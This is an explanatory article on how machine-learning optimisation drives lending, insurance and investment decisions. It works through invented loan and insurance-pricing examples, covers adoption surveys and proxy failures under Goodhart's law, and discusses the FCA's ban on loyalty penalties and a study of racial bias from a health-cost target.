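# Machine-learning optimisation in financial decisions and the governance of its hidden assumptions

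## How a business goal becomes an automated decision

Machine-learning optimisation in finance uses models fitted to past data to make financial decisions, such as which applicants get a loan, what an insurance policy costs, or which shares a fund buys. The system picks the action that maximises or minimises some number, such as expected profit. This number, called the objective function, is a proxy for what the firm wants, and how good a proxy it is depends on conditions in the world. A hidden assumption is a condition that must hold for the decisions to be good but that nobody has stated or tested.

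People priced risk from records of past outcomes long before computers. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) opens with Edmond Halley, who in 1693 turned records of births and deaths in the city of Breslau into a table of survival by age. The English crown was then selling life annuities at fourteen times the yearly payment, which was too cheap for young buyers and too expensive for old ones. Halley used his table to work out the odds of dying within the next year at each age, and derived a pricing formula from it. A modern lender works on the same principle, with more data about each person and often without anyone looking at the individual case.

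A lender automates a decision in six steps: it defines a business goal, chooses a measurable target, assembles training data, fits a model, sets a decision threshold, and takes an action that has consequences for the applicant. The example below is a hypothetical £12,000 consumer loan, repayable over five years, and all its figures are invented.

### From the goal to a fitted model

The lender wants to make profitable loans to people who will repay them. No database has a column for that goal, so someone has to choose a target, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the usual example of a bank that predicts "creditworthiness" by predicting the probability of a missed payment. The invented lender's target is default within 12 months. This target is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that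 matters.

A project can replace its business goal with a series of proxies. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a US company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted car finance. One of the two researchers worked for six months as a data scientist in the parent firm. Managers wanted better "lead quality" so that dealers would keep buying. Staff agreed that a good lead was a person whom a dealer could finance, and set out to predict each dealer's financing decisions. Few dealers shared those decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which the company held for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis and some word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so the task became predicting who scored above 500. In the band from 476 to 525, the models did barely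 better than chance, and the company halted the project. Each substitution was reasonable when the team made it, but together they put four steps between what the models predicted and the aim of keeping dealers as customers.

Next the lender gathers records of past borrowers for whom it knows the target. In the public dataset that *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) uses, these records include age, monthly income, debt ratio, use of available credit, number of dependants and past late payments, and the target is serious delinquency within two years. Such records always lag by the length of the target period, so with a 12-month target the invented lender's newest usable loan is a year old. The lender also never observes whether the people it declined would have repaid, a problem that *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes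 in both lending and hiring. Outcomes that are known only for the cases an earlier decision approved are called selective labels.

Supervised learning turns the records into a predictor. Each record pairs a set of inputs with a known answer, the label. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimise the average loss over the records. Testing then measures the model's performance on records not used in training. A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training records, so that it does well on those records and worse on the test. Hardt and Recht explain that this procedure assumes a fixed process generates the data. A good test result is therefore evidence only about how the model will perform on new cases from that process.

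Boosted decision trees are a common model for tables of borrowers. A single tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? do card balances exceed 80% of their limits?), and each path through the questions ends in a number. One tree is crude, so boosting builds hundreds in sequence. The algorithm compares the first tree's output with the real outcomes, fits a second tree to the remaining errors, adds a small fraction of its output to the total, and repeats. Developers usually stop adding trees once results on held-back records stop improving. A formula then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability of default. The method picks up combinations that nobody specified, for instance that high card balances matter more when the credit history is short, but a person cannot work out the finished rule by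 reading hundreds of overlapping trees.

### Predicting, deciding and optimising

Suppose the model gives an applicant a 12% probability of default. To decide whether to lend, somebody must also say what the outcomes are worth. In the invented example, a repaid loan earns £800 and a default loses £5,000, because a defaulting borrower owes £10,000 on average and the lender recovers half. Banks conventionally split expected loss into the probability of default, the share of the debt lost in a default and the amount owed at that point. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) starts from this decomposition.

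Writing p for the probability of default, lending pays if

(1 − p) × 800 > p × 5,000

which rearranges to p < 800 / 5,800, or 13.8%. This is the decision threshold, the predicted value at which the decision changes from approve to decline. The applicant at 12% is worth £704 − £600 = £104 on average and gets the loan. An applicant at 20% would lose the lender £360 on average and does not. Now let recoveries fall, so that a default costs £6,500. The threshold drops to 800 / 7,300, or 11.0%, and the applicant at 12% becomes a loss of £76. Neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

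Hardt and Recht prove the general rule, which is to take the action with the lower expected loss in each case. This means comparing the odds of the two outcomes with a ratio of costs. The invented lender should lend when repayment is at least 6.25 times as likely as default. Their proof treats every case separately because no constraint ties one decision to another. A lender with a fixed sum to lend does face such a constraint, since money it withholds from one applicant can go to the next. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) explicitly assumes that the freed capital goes to another customer with the average probability of default. If that average is 10% in the loan example, the money would earn an expected £220 elsewhere, and the highest default probability at which the lender should approve the current applicant falls from 13.8% to 10%.

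The formula above can also be used in reverse, to infer a cost ratio from a lender's threshold. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System* treats the threshold as the lender's implicit risk preference, using 10% as an example. Under the formula, a lender with a 10% threshold acts as if a default costs nine times what a good loan earns, whether or not anyone there has calculated the ratio.

The choice of threshold can have a large effect on costs. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) varied only the threshold of a boosted model that predicted which telecoms customers would leave. Across 1,409 test customers, the total cost was $311,496 at the default threshold of 0.50 and $59,300 at 0.04. Evidence closer to lending comes from *From Prediction to Decision* (2026), whose method trains a model on the value of its decisions instead of the accuracy of its predictions. On a Czech loan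 dataset and a customer-departure dataset, the extra training had almost nothing left to gain. Setting the threshold after ordinary training already captured about 86–92% of the gap between never intervening and acting with perfect foresight. Two public datasets cannot show what a particular bank would gain, but they suggest checking the costs before buying a better model.

Optimising means searching a set of possible choices for the one that scores best. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe any such problem by its decision variables, its objective and its constraints. The loan decision involves two of these problems. In training, the variables are the model's internal numbers and the objective is prediction error. In setting the threshold, the variable is the cut-off and the objective is expected profit in pounds. Reducing prediction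 error does not always increase profit. If a model correctly revises an applicant from 50% to 40%, it becomes more accurate, but the decision stays the same because both figures are on the same side of the cut-off. Constraints can express ethical values as well as budget limits. A lender might, for example, require similar approval rates across groups, and Laufer and colleagues note that fairness is often included as a constraint.

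### The action and what follows from it

The last step is an offer or a refusal, made by software alone or by a person who sees the software's recommendation. AI agents, which act through software tools and have some freedom to choose the steps, still usually make recommendations. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2% of respondents to the survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had deployed agents with broad autonomy.

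Acting on a prediction can change the outcome that was predicted. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of bail. A court may set a higher amount because it expects the defendant to reoffend, and the higher amount can make reoffending more likely. Similarly, a lender that charges risky applicants a higher rate raises their monthly payments, and some of them will default because of the higher payments. The lender's records hold outcomes under the old rates, so the model's 12% is an estimate for a loan the lender may no longer be offering.

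Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that builds such effects into the problem. A program observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and then observes the new situation. Training looks for the policy (the rule from situations to actions) with the highest total reward over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, unlike in ordinary prediction, the program's actions influence the data it will see later, and a good decision may require a short-term sacrifice. Selling a large block of shares over a day is an example, because each sale pushes down the price of the next. The program also has to balance exploration, trying an action to learn what it yields, against exploitation, using what already works. A lender explores when it approves a few applicants above its threshold to find out whether they repay, and it loses money on those who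 default. Because the reward determines everything the program learns, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, want firms to review a trading system's reward function as rigorously as any other risk policy.

### What the loan calculation takes for granted

The 13.8% threshold came from two figures and one inequality. It is the right place to stop lending only under these conditions:

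- The target captures the goal. Take an applicant with a 6% chance of defaulting in the first year and a 15% chance over the full five. On the 12-month target the loan appears to earn £452. Over its life it loses £70.
- The estimate is accurate. If the true probability behind a predicted 12% is 16%, the expected gain of £104 is really a loss of £128.
- The past resembles the future. A recession that raises default probabilities by half takes the 12% applicant to 18% and the expected result to −£244.
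- The applicants seen resemble those unseen. The model learned from people whom earlier rules approved, and it now scores everybody who applies.
- Applicants do not react to the rule. Once word gets round that the number of open credit cards counts, people can close cards before they apply without becoming any likelier to repay.
- Other lenders do not change the market. If a rival starts offering the safest borrowers a better rate, the people who still accept this lender's offer may be riskier than past borrowers with the same score.
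- Everything left out of the formula is worth nothing. Add £300 for the later business that a satisfied borrower brings, and the threshold rises to 18.0%. Count instead £2,000 of harm to each borrower who defaults, and it falls to 10.3%.

Wang and colleagues give an overlapping list of seven flaws that they find across automated decisions about people, including target mismatch, shifts between training and use, and strategic behaviour. They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids these flaws. That is a heavy burden of proof, and a human underwriter working from experience depends on several of the same conditions. A lender's system should be compared with whatever the lender would do otherwise. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a blog post about a research paper, reports a similar view that introducing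 such a system is a policy change and that it should be evaluated against the decision process that would exist without it.

Any condition on the list can be a stated assumption or a hidden one. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation* states its rule about where a rejected applicant's capital goes, so readers can dispute it and substitute another figure. The same rule would be hidden if it were in a spreadsheet that nobody opens. An assumption can also be stated at first and become hidden later. When the car-finance project failed, Passi and Barocas found a business analyst attributing the failure to the difficulty of telling scores just above 500 from scores just below. His explanation left out the original difficulty of defining a good lead.

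Hidden assumptions differ from programming mistakes, though both contribute to what banks call model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model output. Suppose a programmer types £500 for the loss on default where the specification has £5,000. The threshold rises to 61.5%, and the lender approves nearly everyone. Anyone who compares the program with its specification can find this coding error. With the 12-month target, the program matches its specification, but the specification is wrong. Objective misspecification is a gap between the objective a system optimises and what its owner wants or the law requires. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it, because the test records use the same target as the training records. The invented lender's model could predict first-year defaults perfectly, pass every test on held-back data, and still approve five-year loans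 that lose money.

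## Where banks, insurers and investors use learned models

In many financial decisions, as in the loan decision above, a model predicts an outcome and a person or program acts on the prediction. Firms made nearly all of these decisions before machine learning, using written rules, simpler statistics or staff judgement. The value of a learned model therefore depends on how much it improves on the earlier method.

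### Banks

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) traces statistical credit scoring to 1941, when Durand applied a classification method to instalment loans. By the 1990s the industry standard was logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about an applicant by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. Lenders often present the weights as a scorecard, on which ten years at the same address might earn 20 points, whatever else is true of the applicant. Boosted trees can let the effect of one fact depend on the others. Logistic regression nevertheless remains the default in regulated retail lending, partly because its weights are easy to interpret and regulators accept scorecards.

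Bank-account records, also called cash-flow data, are an important new input. They show income, reserves and spending, whereas a credit report lists debts and missed payments. *Sharpening the Focus* (2025), by FinRegLab, a US non-profit that tests new data and methods in lending, examines bank statements as a supplement to the personal credit scores of small-business owners. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that tried social-media posts, psychometric tests and networks of connected borrowers. Such sources may help most with applicants whose credit history is too short for a conventional score. Typically, software approves clearly safe applications, declines clearly risky ones and sends the rest to an underwriter.

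In fraud detection, a model estimates within a fraction of a second the probability that someone other than the account holder is making a payment. It uses the amount, the merchant, the device, the location and the pattern of recent payments. The software blocks the payment if the probability is above one threshold. If it is only above a lower threshold, the software may ask the customer to confirm or pass the case to an analyst. Banks previously relied on handwritten rules, such as stopping any foreign purchase over £500 on a card never used abroad. Many still run such rules alongside the model.

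Collections begin after a missed payment. The bank wants to know who will catch up unaided, who would respond to a call or a reduced payment plan, and how much of the debt it will recover. The older practice was to act by days overdue, for instance with a letter at 30 days and a call at 60. Models also use the borrower's account activity and responses to earlier messages, and software then sends a message or queues the case for staff. A useful model predicts how much an action would change repayment, since a call makes no difference if the borrower would pay anyway or would not pay whatever the bank does. Researchers have studied recoveries less than defaults, and Baesens and colleagues suggest that a shortage of public data may be the reason.

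### Insurers

An insurer sets a price before it knows what the policy will cost, so it usually estimates the cost by multiplying the expected number of claims by the expected size of a claim. In an invented example, an 8% chance of a £3,000 claim gives an expected cost of £240, to which the insurer adds expenses and a margin. Actuaries have long estimated both parts with generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. In a typical one, each rating factor multiplies the price by a fixed amount. Boosted trees aren't restricted to fixed multipliers. Car insurers can also use telematics, which are records of speed, braking and time of travel from a phone or a device in the car. Software issues most standard quotes without human involvement. Some insurers use a second model to predict whether a customer will accept the quote, and the price may then depend on willingness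 to pay as well as on risk.

Underwriting is deciding whether to offer cover and on what terms. Life insurers traditionally asked applicants to complete a medical questionnaire and sometimes have an examination, and an underwriter assessed the results using a manual. With a model that predicts mortality from prescription or health records, an insurer can let low-risk applicants skip the examination, while an underwriter still handles the difficult cases.

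Insurers use models to predict the final cost of a claim and the probability that it is fraudulent, based on photographs of the damage and the text of the claimant's report. Software can pay a small, ordinary claim at once and refers suspicious ones to an investigator. Previously, a claims handler read each file and applied written guidelines.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 18 of the 19 insurers that responded (95%) said they used AI, the highest share of any sector. General insurance was also one of the three areas where firms most often reported high-materiality uses, meaning those on which much depends because of their exposure or purpose.

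### Investors

Return forecasting estimates how much each share will gain or lose over the next day or month. Forecasters traditionally relied on analysts' judgement and linear regressions on a few characteristics, such as company size, the ratio of book value to market value, and recent returns. Learned models can use hundreds of characteristics along with news text, company filings and card-spending data. A fund manager may treat the forecast as one input among several or pass it directly to a portfolio optimiser.

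Portfolio construction turns forecasts into holdings. In the standard formulation, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an optimiser chooses the share of money in each asset to maximise expected return minus a penalty for risk, subject to limits. Firms use machine learning hoping to improve the forecasts, but overfitted forecasts lead the optimiser to the wrong holdings. A manager usually reviews the proposed portfolio, though some funds make the trades automatically.

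Order execution is the most automated of the three tasks. Traders once used their own judgement to split large sales into smaller ones and limit the fall in price. Later, programs spread the sales over the day in proportion to the usual trading volume. Learned models now use the order book, the live list of unfilled bids and offers, to predict volume and the effect of each sale on the price. The program then chooses the timing and size of each sale within limits that a trader sets.

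Firms are more cautious about letting software choose what to buy. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. They could still use automated systems to execute trades that a person has already decided on.

### How many firms use AI, and how much they delegate

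The most recent UK figures come from the fourth Bank of England and FCA survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a law-firm summary, reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. It warns that both the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, so the increase does not measure growth within a fixed group of firms. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), written while the survey was open, noted that participation was voluntary, and firms with more AI to report may have been more likely to take part.

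Figures about systems also weight large firms heavily. According to Lewis Silkin, ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those with high materiality. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of systems, and the largest area of use was operations and IT. The 86% may therefore include firms that use AI only to draft documents or write software. The 2024 survey gave more detail on model types and found that gradient boosting, the method behind boosted trees, accounted for 32% of uses.

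According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), vendors supplied 39% of all systems in 2026, and their share of high-materiality systems rose from 35% in 2024 to 53%. A firm will find it harder to know what a model assumes if it bought the model rather than built it, whatever its legal duties. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems.

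Agents were common in the full survey, where 80% of firms had deployed them. DIGIT gives the breakdown by autonomy, in which a firm could report several levels:

- 80% had agents that support human decisions.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

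No more than 9% had or planned within a year to have agents that execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

A conventional scoring system can decline a loan without an AI agent and without anyone looking at the application, so the 2026 figure of 2% does not measure how many financial decisions are automatic. The 2024 survey measured this more directly. Firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses and fully autonomous decision-making in 2%. The matching 2% figures do not show that autonomy stayed the same, because the 2024 figure is a share of uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms.

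The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (April 2026) covers more countries. Its 628 respondents are 352 financial firms plus AI vendors and regulators. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 81% of the financial firms reported adopting AI at some level. Fraud detection had reached at least the pilot stage at 57% of firms, and credit risk modelling at 54%. Trading and portfolio uses had reached that stage at 48% of firms in advanced economies and 35% elsewhere. The sample has a relatively high share of small firms, and 203 of the 352 are fintechs (technology-based financial companies), so it does not represent the large banks that hold most customers' accounts.

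Other surveys give very different figures for AI agents. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* covers a survey by Hong Kong's securities regulator, and *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) covers one by a Hong Kong research institute. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit.

| Reported in | Firms surveyed | Use of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal 500 | 105 UK firms, 2026 | 80% deployed; 2% with broad autonomy |
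| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 352 firms worldwide, October 2025 to January 2026 | 23% in wider use, 29% piloting |
| HK01 | 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed Hong Kong affiliates, July to August 2026 | 30% using, 25% piloting |
| Zhou | Hong Kong financial institutions, January to July 2026 | 13% using, 56% planning |
| CIO Dive | Financial services firms, report of June 2026 | 62% deployed; 93% of these give agents autonomy |

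The results of two surveys of the same city in the same year differ by a factor of more than two. Differences in sample, timing and the definition of an agent could each explain part of this. The definition of "autonomy" can vary just as much. The UK firms whose agents act within predefined rules might well count as granting autonomy under a looser definition, which would narrow the gap between 2% and 93%.

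### How much better the predictions are

Studies of credit models usually compare them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A gain of one AUC point, or 0.01, means the model correctly orders one more such pair in every hundred.

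In 2015, Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods across several credit datasets, and their study became the main benchmark for this literature. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* summarises the result as a consistent gain of 3–5 AUC points for ensembles, such as boosted trees, which combine many models.

A more recent FinRegLab study, Zhao and Cochran's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), found a smaller gain. It used anonymised US credit-bureau and bank-account records to build models with logistic regression and with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and tested them on new accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. With credit-bureau data alone, logistic regression scored 0.8653 and XGBoost 0.8831, a gain of 1.8 points. Adding cash-flow data to the logistic regression raised its score by only 0.3 points, and using XGBoost with both kinds of data raised it by 2.0. The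 sample contained few people with little or no credit history, for whom Zhao and Cochran expected cash-flow data to help most.

In other data, the inputs mattered more than the method. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) tested a version of logistic regression that treats a borrower's daily records as a curve over time. This model scored 0.8996, against 0.8940 for XGBoost and 0.8902 for standard logistic regression, though its lead over XGBoost was too small to rule out chance. Most of its improvement over standard logistic regression came from information within the month. With only month-end figures, it scored 0.8920, and its remaining advantage was not statistically significant.

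The way researchers split the data also affects the comparison. A random split mixes old and new loans in both the training and test records, but a lender has to predict new loans from old ones. *PaMIR* (2026), an open benchmark of public default datasets, reports results both ways. On twelve of its datasets, boosted trees beat logistic regression eight times under random splits. When the loans were split by order of arrival, boosted trees won five times, lost six and tied once. On one dataset the boosted model's AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.800, still well above that of logistic regression, which slipped from 0.703 to 0.697. With fewer than 300 known outcomes, logistic regression was slightly ahead on average, and with more, boosting pulled ahead.

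A newer type of model, the tabular foundation model, is designed for these small samples. Developers pre-train it on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. A lender then gives it past loans and new applications together, and the model returns default probabilities without further training. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 default datasets. The newest foundation models had the best average results, and their lead was largest where data were scarce or defaults rare. A lender that uses one also assumes that patterns in the artificial tables carry over to its own borrowers, which it is poorly placed to check.

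Share returns are much harder to predict than defaults. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, used data on nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016 and kept the last 30 years for testing. They measured R², the proportion of the variation in monthly returns that the forecasts explain. A linear model with three characteristics reached 0.16%, and the best neural network 0.40%. A plain linear regression on all 900-plus predictors did worse than forecasting zero for every share. Kelly, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Asset Pricing Models*, used the architecture behind language models and report large reductions in pricing errors compared with earlier machine-learning models.

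### From better predictions to better decisions and higher profit

A higher AUC does not guarantee better lending decisions, because the measure depends only on the order of the scores. If every predicted probability rose by five percentage points, the AUC would stay the same, but the invented lender with its 13.8% threshold would decline an applicant whose risk is 9%, because the model would predict 14%.

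Zhao and Cochran simulated approvals. With a cut-off of 3% predicted risk, which they consider typical of mainstream lenders, XGBoost on credit-bureau data raised the approval rate from 65.2% to 67.7%. The share of defaulters who were approved fell by at least 9%. At the higher cut-offs of subprime lenders, the effect on approvals shrank or turned negative, while the reduction in approved defaulters grew. The same model could therefore expand lending at one firm and reduce it at another. The simulations used accounts that some lender had already opened, and two large lenders, JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, funded the study. The study did not measure any lender's profit.

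The profit from a new model depends on the value of each decision it changes. Suppose the invented lender adopts a model that declines 100 people the old one approved. If 20 of them would have defaulted, the lender avoids £100,000 of losses and gives up £64,000 of earnings, so it gains £36,000. If only 12 would have defaulted, it avoids £60,000 of losses and gives up £70,400 of earnings, so it loses £10,400. Any gain must also cover the new data, staff and checks the model needs. Researchers have proposed measures that include such costs and benefits, and Baesens and colleagues review several, but AUC is still the usual measure.

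Evidence on how AI affects profits is weak. In the Cambridge survey, 40% of respondents said AI had increased their profitability and 43% reported no change. Firms with specialised uses, such as trading or treasury management, reported gains more often than firms that had automated routine tasks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cautions that this does not establish cause, and that respondents may have championed the projects themselves. Measuring the value of AI was difficult for 55% of financial firms and 76% of large ones.

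For investors, even a tiny R² can be valuable, because a fund can spread its bets over thousands of shares. Gu, Kelly and Xiu tested a portfolio that bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest. Its annual Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns, was 1.35, more than double that of a leading regression-based strategy. Investors may be unable to capture much of such a gain in practice. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, found that the profits of deep-learning strategies came largely from shares that are hard to trade, such as those of very small or distressed companies. Excluding those shares reduced the profits considerably, and reasonable trading costs reduced them further because the strategies traded so often.

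## Objectives that leave out part of the goal

A more accurate model improves decisions only if the firm has given it the right objective. The invented lender's 12-month default target was an example of objective misspecification. A misspecified objective may do little harm while staff only look at the score. It does more harm once a program searches thousands of actions for the one that scores highest, because some actions raise the score without serving the goal.

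Economists call this effect Goodhart's law. The monetary economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control, a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes in full. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the law and Marilyn Strathern with spreading the new wording.

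### Noise, extremes, manipulation and missing costs

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four types of proxy failure: noise, failure at extremes, manipulation, and proxies that accompany the goal without causing it. As an example of the last type, if savers repay reliably, a bank will not make other borrowers reliable by opening savings accounts for them. In addition to these failures, financial objectives often leave out a cost altogether.

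Noise is the easiest to analyse. Suppose a proxy P is the sum of the goal G and an error E. The two are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and the same variance. An option scores 3 on the proxy. Since G and E play identical roles in the sum, each accounts for half of it on average, so the option is worth 1.5 on the goal. The general formula is

average G, given P = P × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of E)

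A firm that picks an option for its high score should therefore expect the result to fall somewhat short of that score, and further short if it picks the best of many trading strategies. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because the same formula can be used to correct the scores. The correction can change which option the firm should pick. An option that scores only 2, but whose error has a quarter of the goal's variance, is worth 1.6 on average, which is more than the option that scores 3 is worth.

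When errors are normally distributed, a higher score still predicts a better result on the goal, even after the correction. This may not hold when very large errors are fairly common. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that how often extreme errors occur (the tail of the error distribution) determines whether pushing the proxy ever higher becomes useless or even harmful. For example, suppose a data-entry fault adds 20 to one score in a thousand. An option that scores 20 almost certainly has the fault, and on average its value on the goal is zero.

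A proxy that works over its usual range can also fail outside it. Among ordinary share portfolios, volatility (how much the value moves from month to month) is a fair guide to the risk of a large loss. But an optimiser that must earn 8% a year with as little volatility as possible may end up selling insurance against market crashes, which brings in small, steady premiums for years and can then lose more than all of them in a week. According to *Embedded Agency*, such failures are harder to anticipate than those caused by noise because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

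People can manipulate a proxy once they know it affects a decision. Mortgage brokers who earn a fee for each approval may learn that stated income strongly affects the score and start rounding incomes up. Stated income then predicts repayment less well than it did in the training records, even though the borrowers are no different.

Finally, a firm's objective can leave out something that matters even if the firm measures that objective exactly, stays within the usual range, and faces no cheating. Collecting more records with the same fields will not help, because none of those fields measures what was left out.

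### A loyalty penalty that nobody requested

A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 customers whose home insurance is due for renewal. Covering each of them costs £400. Half compare prices every year and will leave if the renewal price is above £450. The other half rarely compare and will stay at any price up to £600. The insurer's objective is the profit on these renewals.

If the firm must charge everyone the same price, only two prices are worth considering. At £450 everybody stays and it makes a profit of 1,000 × £50 = £50,000. At £600 half the customers leave and it makes 500 × £200 = £100,000, the highest profit possible with a single price.

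The insurer then fits a model to past renewals. The model predicts how likely each customer is to accept each possible price, and an optimiser picks the price that maximises

(price − £400) × probability of acceptance

for each customer separately. It charges £450 to the customers who compare and £600 to those who do not. The profit is £25,000 + £100,000 = £125,000.

Loyal customers now pay £150 more than other customers for the same cover. Nobody at the insurer asked for a loyalty penalty, and the data may not include a loyalty field. Automatic renewal, age and the time since the customer last phoned could be enough to predict who will stay. The program has no errors and the model's predictions are correct, but nothing in the objective discourages charging people more because they do not check prices.

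Suppose the insurer now estimates that every £600 renewal will eventually cost it £160 in complaints, redress and lost goodwill. Individual prices then earn £45,000, less than the £50,000 from charging everyone £450, so the penalty disappears. If the estimate is £140, individual prices earn £55,000 and the penalty stays. What loyal customers pay therefore depends on whether the insurer's estimate is above or below £150, even though the cost is very hard to measure.

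A law requiring one price for all renewals would not help the loyal customers in this example, because the insurer would charge £600 and lose the others. Competition for new business can change the result. Suppose the insurer could also attract 1,200 new customers who will pay up to £450, and the law requires the same price for them too. The insurer would then earn £110,000 at £450 and £100,000 at £600, so it would charge everyone £450, including the loyal customers.

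### The FCA's ban on higher renewal prices

UK insurers charged loyalty penalties. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* began in October 2018, a month after the charity Citizens Advice complained to the competition authority about loyalty pricing in five markets, including home insurance. Actuarial Post's *FCA measures on loyalty penalty for home and car insurance* reports the study's main estimate that 6 million loyal policyholders would have saved £1.2 billion in 2018, or £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk.

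*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that most firms used complex and opaque techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch, and took this into account when setting prices. Those customers then faced price increases year after year. The study is good evidence that loyal customers were penalised, but it does not show that optimisers produced the penalty by accident, because firms that look for customers who are unlikely to leave and then charge them more know roughly what they are doing.

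Since 1 January 2022, an insurer renewing a home or motor policy must not charge more than it would charge an equivalent new customer. The rule applies to the price rather than the data used to set it, so an insurer cannot avoid it by replacing one indicator of loyalty with another. It also covers related extras sold with the policy.

Chan and colleagues, who are economists at the FCA, compared prices before and after the ban:

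| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Home insurance | Existing customers paid £95.38 more | Existing customers paid £49.17 more |
| Motor insurance | New customers paid £20.76 more | New customers paid £109.19 more |

The FCA counts the wider gap between the motor premiums of new and renewing customers as a success. Renewing drivers are on average much lower risks, so they should pay less, but before the ban yearly increases had cancelled out most of that advantage. The FCA investigated individual firms whose figures still suggested a loyalty penalty, and generally concluded that the firms had made technical pricing errors or could explain the difference.

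Comparing average prices cannot separate the effect of the ban from inflation, so Chan and colleagues also estimated what prices would have been without the rule. In motor insurance, they estimated that the ban reduced the average price by £6.63 per policy. Over ten years this would save drivers about £1.6 billion (range £163 million to £3.0 billion). The FCA had originally forecast £2.5 billion. In home insurance, they found no statistically significant effect on prices. The ban probably reduced the penalty for loyalty, but the evidence that it made insurance cheaper on average is weaker. Prices for new customers rose in both markets.

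### Medical spending, medical need and length of stay

The objective in the renewal example was profit, which left out fairness. A well-meant objective can also use the wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra-care programmes meant for those with the greatest health needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the reasonable view that sicker people cost more to treat.

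Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, and compared the health of patients whom the algorithm had given the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of its accuracy would not have found the fault, which was the use of cost as the target. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

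If equally sick patients had had the same chance of enrolment, the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Predicting the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The results come from one hospital, but they are unusually clear evidence on the choice of target, because only the target changed. The noise formula would not have been enough here, because the difference between cost and need was not random and consistently disadvantaged Black patients.

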